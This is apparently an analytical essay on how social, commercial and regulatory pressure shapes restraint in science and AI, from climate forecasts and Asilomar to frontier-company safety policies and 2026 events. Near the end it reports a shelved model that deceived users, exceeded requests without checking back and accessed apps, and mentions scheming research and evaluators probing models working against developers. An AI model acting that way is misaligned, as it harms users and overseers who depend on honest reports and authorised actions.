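| 1990 | Warming of about 0.3°C per decade | Slightly slower warming |
| 1996 | Almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over 30 years | 9 cm |
| 2001 | Sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| 2013 | Sea-level rise from 2007 to 2018 | Highly consistent with the projection |

The 1996 projection was accurate partly by luck. It underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than two centimetres, but according to *Sea levels are rising as predicted*, it also slightly overestimated how much the oceans would expand as they warmed. The understatement therefore seems to have been mostly about ice. Alexis Berg, a climate researcher at Harvard, told Science Feedback that scientists' early predictions about polar ice were very cautious because they knew so little about it. That uncertainty could explain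 the low estimates without any social pressure, but it doesn't explain why scientists chose low numbers instead of a wider range.

Hansen's own forecast suggests that some of his colleagues' silence was disagreement. He supposed that the ice sheets would add one centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and that the amount would double every decade. Nine decades of doubling give

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm

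or about five metres by 2095. He admitted that he could not prove the ten-year doubling time. He also thought there was no great gap between his position and that of much of the relevant scientific community. If colleagues had merely been too shy to say so, we would expect published forecasts to have moved close to five metres as the subject became respectable. The highest upper projection since 2013 in the 2018 database is 2.5 metres, and the Antarctic Environments Portal now gives a range of 0.28 to 1.01 metres by 2100. These numbers may still be too low. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a recent paper warning that models of the ice sheets still miss some processes. But few scientists seem to have agreed with Hansen about five metres.

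Once a worry becomes respectable, social pressure against voicing it can also become pressure against doubting it. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* accuses the climate movement of turning against doubt, even though uncertainty about the damage was a good reason to cut emissions. A scientist who thought a particular disaster was unlikely might then hesitate to say so.

AI researchers can't easily check their forecasts against observations, as climate scientists did. Satellites measure sea level continuously, so a forecast that is too low will be visibly wrong within a few decades, but a 5% estimate of extinction can't be tested until it is too late to learn from the result. Many AI researchers would also be warning about products that fund their salaries, whereas the commercial pressure on climate scientists came mostly from companies they didn't work for.

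### Geoengineering after Crutzen

Many climate scientists stayed away from solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by putting sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanoes do. They avoided it even though the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had suggested it in the 1970s and America's national academies had discussed it in a 1992 report. They feared that a cheap fix, or even the hope of one, would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions.

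In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, published an article in *Climatic Change* calling for research on the sulphur method. He still preferred emissions cuts but doubted that governments would make them, and he noted that sulphur pollution was already cooling the planet, so cleaning up the air would make warming worse. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wanted the research to go ahead. He wrote in a commentary published with the article that some people had opposed its publication even after peer review, for reasons that were sincere but not wholly scientific.

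Many more papers on geoengineering followed. Britain's Royal Society published a major report in 2009, and in 2021 a committee of the US national academies recommended spending $100–200 million on research over five years. Crutzen looks like the famous early speaker in a threshold model. He had a Nobel Prize and a long record of protecting the atmosphere, so he was hard to dismiss as a crank or a friend of the oil industry. But emissions had kept rising for years, which gave other scientists their own reason to reconsider. We can't tell from the papers' timing how many of their authors would have waited without him.

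Outdoor experiments remained controversial for longer than papers and computer models. In 2012 British researchers cancelled a plan to spray a small amount of water from a balloon, after disputes about patents and the lack of rules for such tests. A Harvard team dropped a planned test flight in Sweden in 2021 after objections from the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, and ended the project three years later without releasing any particles. In 2022 a group of academics called on governments to agree never to use solar geoengineering. Many of these critics had read the research and objected because they thought it made a dangerous technology more likely, not because they were enforcing an old taboo out of habit.

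Two differences weaken the comparison with AI. Crutzen made it more respectable to study a risky technology, whereas people who warn about AI usually want more restraint. His critics more closely resemble AI safety researchers who fear that describing a dangerous ability will help someone build it. The geoengineering industry also barely existed in 2006, so Crutzen's article threatened nobody's profits, and scientists could argue about it without worrying about their employers' reactions.

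### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists went further in the 1970s and agreed to stop some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and other scientists worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had made joining DNA much easier, and biologists at a conference voted to send a letter of concern to the National Academy of Sciences.

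The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, such as giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics that they did not already resist. The eleven signatories included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new technique. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

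In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to allow most experiments, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The safest work needed only an ordinary laboratory, while riskier work required sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They ruled out a few experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into detailed rules for the research it funded.

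Restraint was respectable because the people asking for it had the most to lose from it. Nobody could accuse Cohen and Boyer of misunderstanding the technique or envying those who could use it. The moratorium also applied to everyone at once, so a biologist who stopped did not expect a rival to publish the same experiment first. We can't separate the effect of easing this competitive worry from the effect of easing the social one in the history. Money and law mattered too, because most of the researchers depended on government grants, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might have to pay damages if an accident hurt someone.

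Some biologists thought the restrictions were a mistake. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that temporary guidelines would become law, and Watson soon regretted having signed the letter. The dangers proved much smaller than many had feared, and the National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules within a few years. Critics see this as proof that the scientists overreacted, but supporters can answer that a pause of a few months was a small sacrifice for finding out how serious the dangers were.

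Other critics thought the scientists had been too narrow. The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Few participants came from outside biology, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. The historian Susan Wright later argued that treating the problem as a technical one that experts could solve with better containment helped biologists avoid outside control. If so, this was boundary-work of the protective kind. The organisers' defence is that a larger agenda might have produced no agreement. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology until a committee of residents had studied them.

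In a 2008 *Nature* article, Berg explained why it would be hard to repeat Asilomar. Most of the scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, he wrote, while many of their successors worked for companies. There was already some commercial interest in the 1970s. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the field agreed on its rules before large profits depended on breaking them. By contrast, AI companies were already spending heavily to overtake one another when the pause letter of 2023 asked them to stop for six months.

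The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar in 2017, deliberately recalling the 1975 conference there. Participants agreed on 23 principles, including one about planning for catastrophic risks. Unlike the signers of the 1974 letter, they did not ask anyone to stop a particular experiment, so their principles would have been much easier to sign.

### GPT-2 and the habit of openness

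In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". Some researchers supported the decision, but many prominent ones openly criticised it. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) cite the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. Others joked about programs that were too dangerous to release.

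The critics joked, but they also had good reasons to object. Machine learning researchers had a strong habit of sharing their work, and thousands of them had recently pledged to boycott a new journal that charged readers. Openness lets scientists check and build on each other's results. If only a few rich laboratories could study the best models, they would gain power over everyone else. Anyone who expected another group to build a similar model soon could also reasonably doubt that secrecy would prevent any harm. Whittlestone and Ovadya think these differences in belief explain much of the quarrel, along with disagreement about how soon more dangerous models would arrive.

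OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The critics were probably right that GPT-2 wasn't dangerous, and Nicholas Carlini still thinks so. But an organisation that waits to find out whether a model is dangerous will often discover that it was safe. If colleagues mock it each time, others will be less willing to wait when the danger is real. NASA had a similar experience with the Arctic ozone warning.

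The mockery of OpenAI did not create a lasting norm against secrecy. In 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid service, and other leading companies soon kept their best models private too. They had commercial reasons to do so, whatever they thought about safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya had pointed out in 2019 that few researchers published everything, often for practical and commercial reasons. Many had withheld code or data without much complaint. OpenAI may have been ridiculed because it gave danger as its reason and got a lot of publicity from it, whereas a laboratory that openly kept a model private to make money might only have seemed greedy.

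### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. The same year, Critch and Krueger complained that computer scientists did not habitually discuss such harms in their publications. A rule for everyone could change this with little risk to any author's reputation, because nobody looks odd for writing a section that every author has to write.

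The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended that other conferences adopt similar rules, but warned that the statements could become "yet another 'ethics stamp'" on badly conceived research. Researchers usually wrote the statement after doing the work, when it was too late to choose a different project. The institute wanted them to think about consequences before they began.

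Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos studied a sample of the statements in 2021. They found that authors discussed subjects such as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, but differed widely in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and published an analysis in 2022, which concluded that a rule like this needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion. Authors want their papers accepted, and a frank account of possible misuse might give a reviewer a reason to object. Authors could also state that the requirement did not apply to their work, which was often fair for theoretical papers.

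These studies compared texts, so they don't show whether the rule led anyone to drop a project or add a safeguard. To find out, researchers would need to know what the authors would have done without the rule. The conference could have required statements for a randomly chosen half of the submissions, which would have let researchers compare the two groups' later work, but it introduced the rule for everyone at once.

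In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that asked authors, among many questions about methods and data, whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. Authors can complete a checklist quickly, and it may remind them of problems they would have forgotten in an essay. But a ticked box gives readers even less evidence of what an author thinks. The conference put the question to thousands of researchers each year, which may have made it more normal to mention harms, though the rise of ChatGPT soon gave them other reasons to do so.

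NeurIPS also had limited power over companies. A conference can reject a paper, but a company that doesn't need the publication can release its model anyway.

### A career in AI safety

Funders of AI safety tried to change behaviour by offering rewards. David Krueger, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, said most academics dismissed work on existential risk as "very fringe" until fairly recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student interested in the subject risked losing her supervisor's respect and might not have found a job.

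*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed, 2023) describes the alternative path that supporters built. A young person might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, find others discussing it on an online forum, and get advice from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers with a large social benefit. She could then apply for a fellowship or a job, perhaps at OpenAI. Competitions for papers and code also offered prize pools of up to $1 million. The organisers increasingly held these at mainstream computer science conferences, where a safety researcher could win money and add a respected venue to her CV.

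Much of the money came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. The largest of them, Coefficient Giving, has granted more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students.

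These rewards probably drew people who would otherwise have stayed away, but we can't tell from the applications why they came. Over the same period, AI improved quickly and famous scientists warned about it. Some applicants may have become worried, some may have been worried for years and finally seen a safe way to act, and others might have wanted a good start in a booming industry. It would help to know what happened to the people MATS narrowly rejected. If most of them found another way to work on safety, the fellowship mattered less than its popularity suggests.

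The new path also changed whose opinion mattered. A doctoral student depends on her supervisor and anonymous reviewers, many of whom may think extinction is a silly subject, while a fellow at a safety organisation depends on mentors and donors who already take it seriously. The fellow can speak about extinction with little social penalty, even if her old department hasn't changed its mind.

Ahmed, who studied the field with colleagues at Princeton, thinks this has created a closed intellectual culture. Newcomers with no ties to effective altruism still have to pass through institutions that its supporters shaped. She fears an "epistemic monoculture", in which one view of safety crowds out work on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring. When Chinese and American experts proposed that companies spend up to 30% of their research budgets on safety, she asked what other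 work this might displace.

Her description of how people enter the field is convincing, but her case that it is a monoculture is less so. She includes privacy, cybersecurity and bias among the subjects safety researchers study. She also describes the worry about extinction as being about a future hundreds of years away, but many of the people she criticises expect the danger within decades. Her essay traces where money and ideas came from, which can't show whether members of the field believe what they say or would be afraid to disagree.

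Transformer gives more direct evidence of insularity. Safety researchers in London and around San Francisco often live, work and date together, and they may be friends with their funders or with staff at the companies they evaluate. Alex Altair, who runs a small research group, said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Krueger had asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary journals and conferences. One common reason was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other reasons were that they did not know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy.

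Insiders have good reasons for some of these habits. Peer review is slow, and a researcher who expects dangerous systems within two years may think there isn't time for it. Reviewers in machine learning are also overworked, and some now have chatbots write their reviews. But people who share a worry are not the best people to spot weak evidence for it. A group of researchers warned that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat mistakes that scientists made fifty years ago when they thought apes were learning language. They pointed out that most of the papers came from a small, close community that already expected powerful AI soon. They still took scheming seriously and wanted stricter experiments.

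Safety researchers also limit who can take part in their technical discussions. The Alignment Forum, one of the main places for these discussions, does not admit people just because they work on alignment professionally. They first have to earn the trust of existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong, a related forum. This keeps out a lot of poor writing, but it also lets insiders decide which critics deserve a hearing, as the anatomists did in Edinburgh. A young researcher who came to doubt the risk of extinction might worry about losing friends and grants if she said so.

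Academia has its prejudices, but its decisions about jobs and funding are spread across many departments and agencies with different opinions. AI safety has only a few large donors and a few companies, and the companies pay much better. A researcher who leaves a sceptical university for a safety job at one of these companies may find that her new colleagues share her worry about AI but that other staff control what she can publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for those about its downsides.

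## Companies: public safety commitments and what lies behind them

Before September 2023, no frontier company had published rules for when it would stop training a dangerous model. By early 2025 about a dozen AI companies had published such rules, and their documents looked much alike. Most list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, then describe how the company will test for them and what safeguards it needs before going further. Each company may have concluded independently that it needed such rules, or some may have adopted them only because their rivals had.

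In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organisations in one field grow alike, whether or not the practices they share work:

- Coercive pressure comes from anyone the organisation depends on. A government might threaten AI companies with a law, or a bank might refuse to buy from a company without a safety policy.
- Imitation is most tempting when nobody knows what works. A new company that is unsure how to test for dangerous abilities can copy Anthropic's tests, and few people will blame it for choosing badly.
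- Professional pressure comes from people who share a training and move between employers. A safety researcher who leaves OpenAI for Google takes her idea of a proper evaluation with her.

A company can give in to social pressure over safety without changing what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a policy because outsiders expect it, then keep it separate from daily work to avoid disruption. Sociologists call this decoupling, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. The people who write a company's safety policy may believe in it, while engineers with a release date to meet rarely open it. Safety-washing is more cynical, because the company uses easy or empty safety gestures to gain a good reputation. An outsider can't tell from reading the policy whether the company is decoupling, safety-washing or following it faithfully.

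### Promises to stop

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It promised to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could build safeguards. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised governments they would publish similar policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

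Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published safety commitments in the last days before the Paris summit, though xAI's was only a draft, and several other companies missed the deadline. If these four had acted out of fear of their own models, we would expect the dates to be more spread out. Governments could do little to latecomers except embarrass them, and that seems to have been enough for the large American companies. The three early adopters had no such deadline. Professional pressure probably influenced them, along with sincere worry, since several of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and the evaluator METR was promoting the same idea to more than one company.

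Companies have since loosened their strictest promises. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals did not. The new version calls for a full outside review in some circumstances, but Anthropic decides whether those circumstances apply. Anthropic said that stopping alone would leave the lead to less careful rivals and make nobody safer. A more cynical explanation, which could also be true, is that the companies made promises that required no sacrifice at the time and withdrew them once they did.

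### The cost of acting alone

LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, modelled the problem behind that explanation. Each member of a group starts with the same amount, which we can call 1, and chooses whether to follow a safety norm. Five numbers determine what happens:

- the size of the group, N
- the cost of cooperating, c, as a share of what each member has
- the critical share of cooperators that the group needs, p*
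- the perceived risk of harm if the group falls short, r
- the perceived magnitude of that harm, m, as a share of what each member has.

If enough members cooperate, each cooperator ends up with 1 − c and everyone else with 1. If too few do, a cooperator can expect 1 − rm − c and everyone else 1 − rm.

LaCroix and Mohseni had researchers in mind, but the same calculations work for companies. Suppose at least three of five companies must cooperate to avoid the risk of an accident, so p* is 0.6. A company that cooperates gives up 10% of what it has. If fewer than three cooperate, there is a 50% chance of an accident in which every company loses 80% of what it has, so each company's expected loss from an accident is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

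| Other companies that cooperate | Result if this company cooperates | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Cooperating benefits this company only if exactly two of the other four cooperate, because only then does its choice decide the outcome. If each of the others is as likely to cooperate as not, the chance of that is 6/16, or 37.5%. The company's average benefit from cooperating is therefore 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 it loses by cooperating.

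In the model, members tend to copy whoever is doing better. With many such groups and no random changes of mind, cooperation would spread from this starting point until about 71% of companies cooperated, but it would die out if fewer than about 29% cooperated at the start. In groups of 20 companies, with the other numbers unchanged, cooperation dies out whatever share of them cooperates at the start, because one company's choice rarely decides the outcome.

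It is encouraging that only a handful of companies train the most capable models, but the result also depends on what their leaders believe. If they thought the expected loss was 0.2 instead of 0.4, the average benefit in the group of five could never exceed 0.075, and none would keep paying 0.1. Competition would be the same as before, so an outsider could easily blame it when the actual cause was a sincere disagreement about the risk. The model also includes only the companies' own losses. In a real catastrophe most of the harm would fall on other people, so companies could reasonably calculate that safety isn't worth its cost to them even when it is well worth it to everyone else.

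LaCroix and Mohseni left rewards for cooperating out of their model, but a good reputation is easy to add as one. If public approval is worth 0.05 to each cooperator, the net cost of cooperating falls by half, and cooperation can survive even in groups of 20.

The model assumes that everyone who claims to cooperate does. A company that published a safety policy and ignored it would gain the 0.05 without losing the 0.1. Unless its own choice decided the outcome, it would do better than an honest rival, and others would copy it. LaCroix and Mohseni point out in a footnote that costless signals can be uninformative or dishonest, while costly ones can promote honesty. So when a company makes a commitment, it helps to ask what the company would give up by keeping it and who could tell if the company broke it.

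### Marking companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies' promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

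The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The individual questions are more revealing than the totals.

| What a company had to show in public | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports what its model can do | 16 |
| It reports what its model should not be used for | 15 |
| It shares information about risks through a forum | 7 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
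| It tests for every kind of risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |

Every company took the step that also serves as advertising. The wish to attract customers explains this better than concern for safety does, and Wang and colleagues also attribute it to the market. The companies showed much less evidence of work that is expensive and hard for customers to see. On protecting their models from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it lists for individual companies don't average to that.) The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated images and sound, overstates what the companies did, because half of them made no such models and most of those passed automatically.

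This pattern would fit decoupling, but a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may have excellent security and prefer not to describe it, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The study also can't show what companies would have done without the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The forum publishes advice on carrying out such commitments, so its members may have learned from one another. They are also the large developers that the White House mainly had in mind.

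Other raters have been less generous. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's panel of experts gave no company an overall grade better than C+, and none better than D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but the experts chose the grades. The average score in Stanford's yearly index of how open companies are about their models fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had changed their questions. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 index, notes that OpenAI named the kinds of data it had used for training but did not state clearly how it had acquired them. If poor grades embarrassed companies much, we would expect more of them to have corrected omissions this easy to fix.

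### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have already tried relying on reputation without enforcement. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole industry's reputation suffered, because most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash argues that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only where the public and government think an industry lacks self-control, can't be trusted or is inherently unsafe.

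In October 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt. They agreed to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets and assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no members for breaking the rules.

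*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. American factories must tell the government how much of each toxic chemical they release, which gave King and Lenox data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then calculated whether each facility released more or less than expected for its size and products.

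Large companies and well-known ones were more likely to belong to the programme, as we would expect if they had the most reputation to lose. But companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to belong. After the programme began, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so they are cautious about saying that membership did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

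The industry's toxic emissions, weighted in this way, fell by nearly half over the period. So a member could have truthfully advertised both its membership and its lower emissions, and customers would have had no reason to suspect that the two were unrelated.

King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Once careless companies could point to the same programme as careful ones, outsiders found it harder to single them out, and the careless ones had less reason to improve. A less damning explanation is that members may have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. AI safety policies could also hide careless companies, and outsiders would find them even harder to identify. Researchers could check the chemical companies against ten years of compulsory reports, but nobody has comparable figures on how often each company's AI systems deceive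 people or break out of tests.

American nuclear power companies had more success with self-regulation after they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The companies were few, government regulation limited competition between them, and they had a regulator to fear. The institute twice gave that regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such backing from a regulator, and antitrust law limited how far it could punish its members.

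Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle (2002). In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King cites a government report crediting his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme. If the report is right, outsiders with good data shamed the industry into accepting checks after shame among its members had failed to produce them.

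Economists later compared members' plants with similar plants elsewhere, using data mostly from before the outside checks began. They found that members' plants had about 16% more toxic pollution but fewer accidents. Accidents make the news and steady pollution mostly doesn't, so a company that cared about its reputation might well work harder on preventing accidents. By the same reasoning, AI companies would put more effort into preventing another embarrassing break-in than into stopping a slow loss of control that nobody had noticed yet.

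### Astra, delayed and then shelved

On 7 August 2026, about two weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model because of its hacking capabilities. The framework therefore had a practical effect on what staff did.

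The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company said that Astra did meet the critical threshold and that OpenAI had greatly strengthened its protections. Meanwhile it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a good reason to revise it, but a company that revises its rules in the same month it has to apply them can also make sure they permit what it wants to do.

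Anthropic's own policy led it to a different decision that month. It said in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted the role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public. Imitation can't explain OpenAI's pause if its closest rival declined to pause. Anthropic was also seen as the safer company and may have had less to prove.

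Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left, along with several other senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another attack by one of their models would have frightened investors. The law had less influence. A bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their models had been before Congress since July, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, but had not passed.

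On 28 September OpenAI went further and confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and did more than people had asked without checking back with them.

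This is the most expensive of the three safety measures, because OpenAI gave up a finished product. It is also the easiest to explain by customer demand. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new model to be much better at working without human help. A business that lets an AI system work on its files unsupervised does not want it to lie about what it did. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month, so customers still had a strong model to use, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

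Reputation probably mattered too. The news broke the day before company leaders met the president at the White House to discuss public fears of AI, a convenient time to look responsible. But the Wall Street Journal reported the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is not how a company would normally seek good publicity, though OpenAI may have been happy to see the story leak. OpenAI's reasons all favored the same decision, so we can learn little from it about which reason was decisive. We would learn more if a company held back a model that customers loved and regulators allowed, because of a danger that only its own researchers could see.

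### "Employee-like" access

Outside evaluators were already testing OpenAI's models before 2026. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and two government institutes among those that had examined its o3 model. But OpenAI controlled their access to information and sometimes what they could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before it was published.

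After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. This looks like ordinary competitive imitation. Anthropic had raised the standard for looking responsible, and OpenAI would have found it hard to offer less because its systems had carried out the attack. Some people doubted the promise would last. NPR reported in October that three safety researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed soon after the promise, had worried that the company would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI replied that it had not abandoned the commitment.

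On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the choice of organisations is good and the work valuable, but that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. Apollo's are the clearest:

- A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, on whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
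- OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.
- If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

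That last rule is the hardest to reconcile with "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that employees "tell you what you're missing". Employees are also unlikely to ask their employer for permission to report something awkward.

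OpenAI answered that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and employees' private messages include things that have nothing to do with safety. The new terms also improve on METR's June terms in one respect, since OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it looks bad. The assessors can see unreleased models, training records and the company's monitoring systems, and they could find something embarrassing, so the arrangement isn't pure safety-washing.

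Still, Altman got the credit in September for a promise that OpenAI would have to carry out later, and by November the company was offering something less burdensome. Reputation explains the promise well but the narrower version less well, because anyone could compare the two, and critics did so within days. Perhaps OpenAI's lawyers and security staff had more influence on the contract than on Altman's post. If the company widens access after Apollo's four months, the pilot will look like a sensible first step.

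By then OpenAI had also made a different promise. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of the board review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He expected the companies to be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), which is much the same approach the chemical companies had relied on.

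OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of keeping the accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger promise. A company with several overlapping commitments can choose which one to be judged by. The accord does at least include outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its first years. In early December the six companies agreed to hire these auditors by the end of the month and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

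The threat of regulation is the best explanation here. The accord raises the possibility of turning its steps into regulation, which gives companies good reason to show that regulation is unnecessary or to help design it. Reputation will matter more once companies are audited, provided that the results are public.

### Slowing down together, and the law against it

American antitrust law makes it legally risky for rivals to agree to slow down together, even though that is the obvious solution if none of them can slow down alone without losing ground. Each company may decide on its own to sell less or improve its product more slowly, even after watching what its rivals do, but competitors generally may not agree to do so.

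On 18 September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accused the companies of an illegal agreement, and based the accusation on public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed their employees' letter on pacing, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

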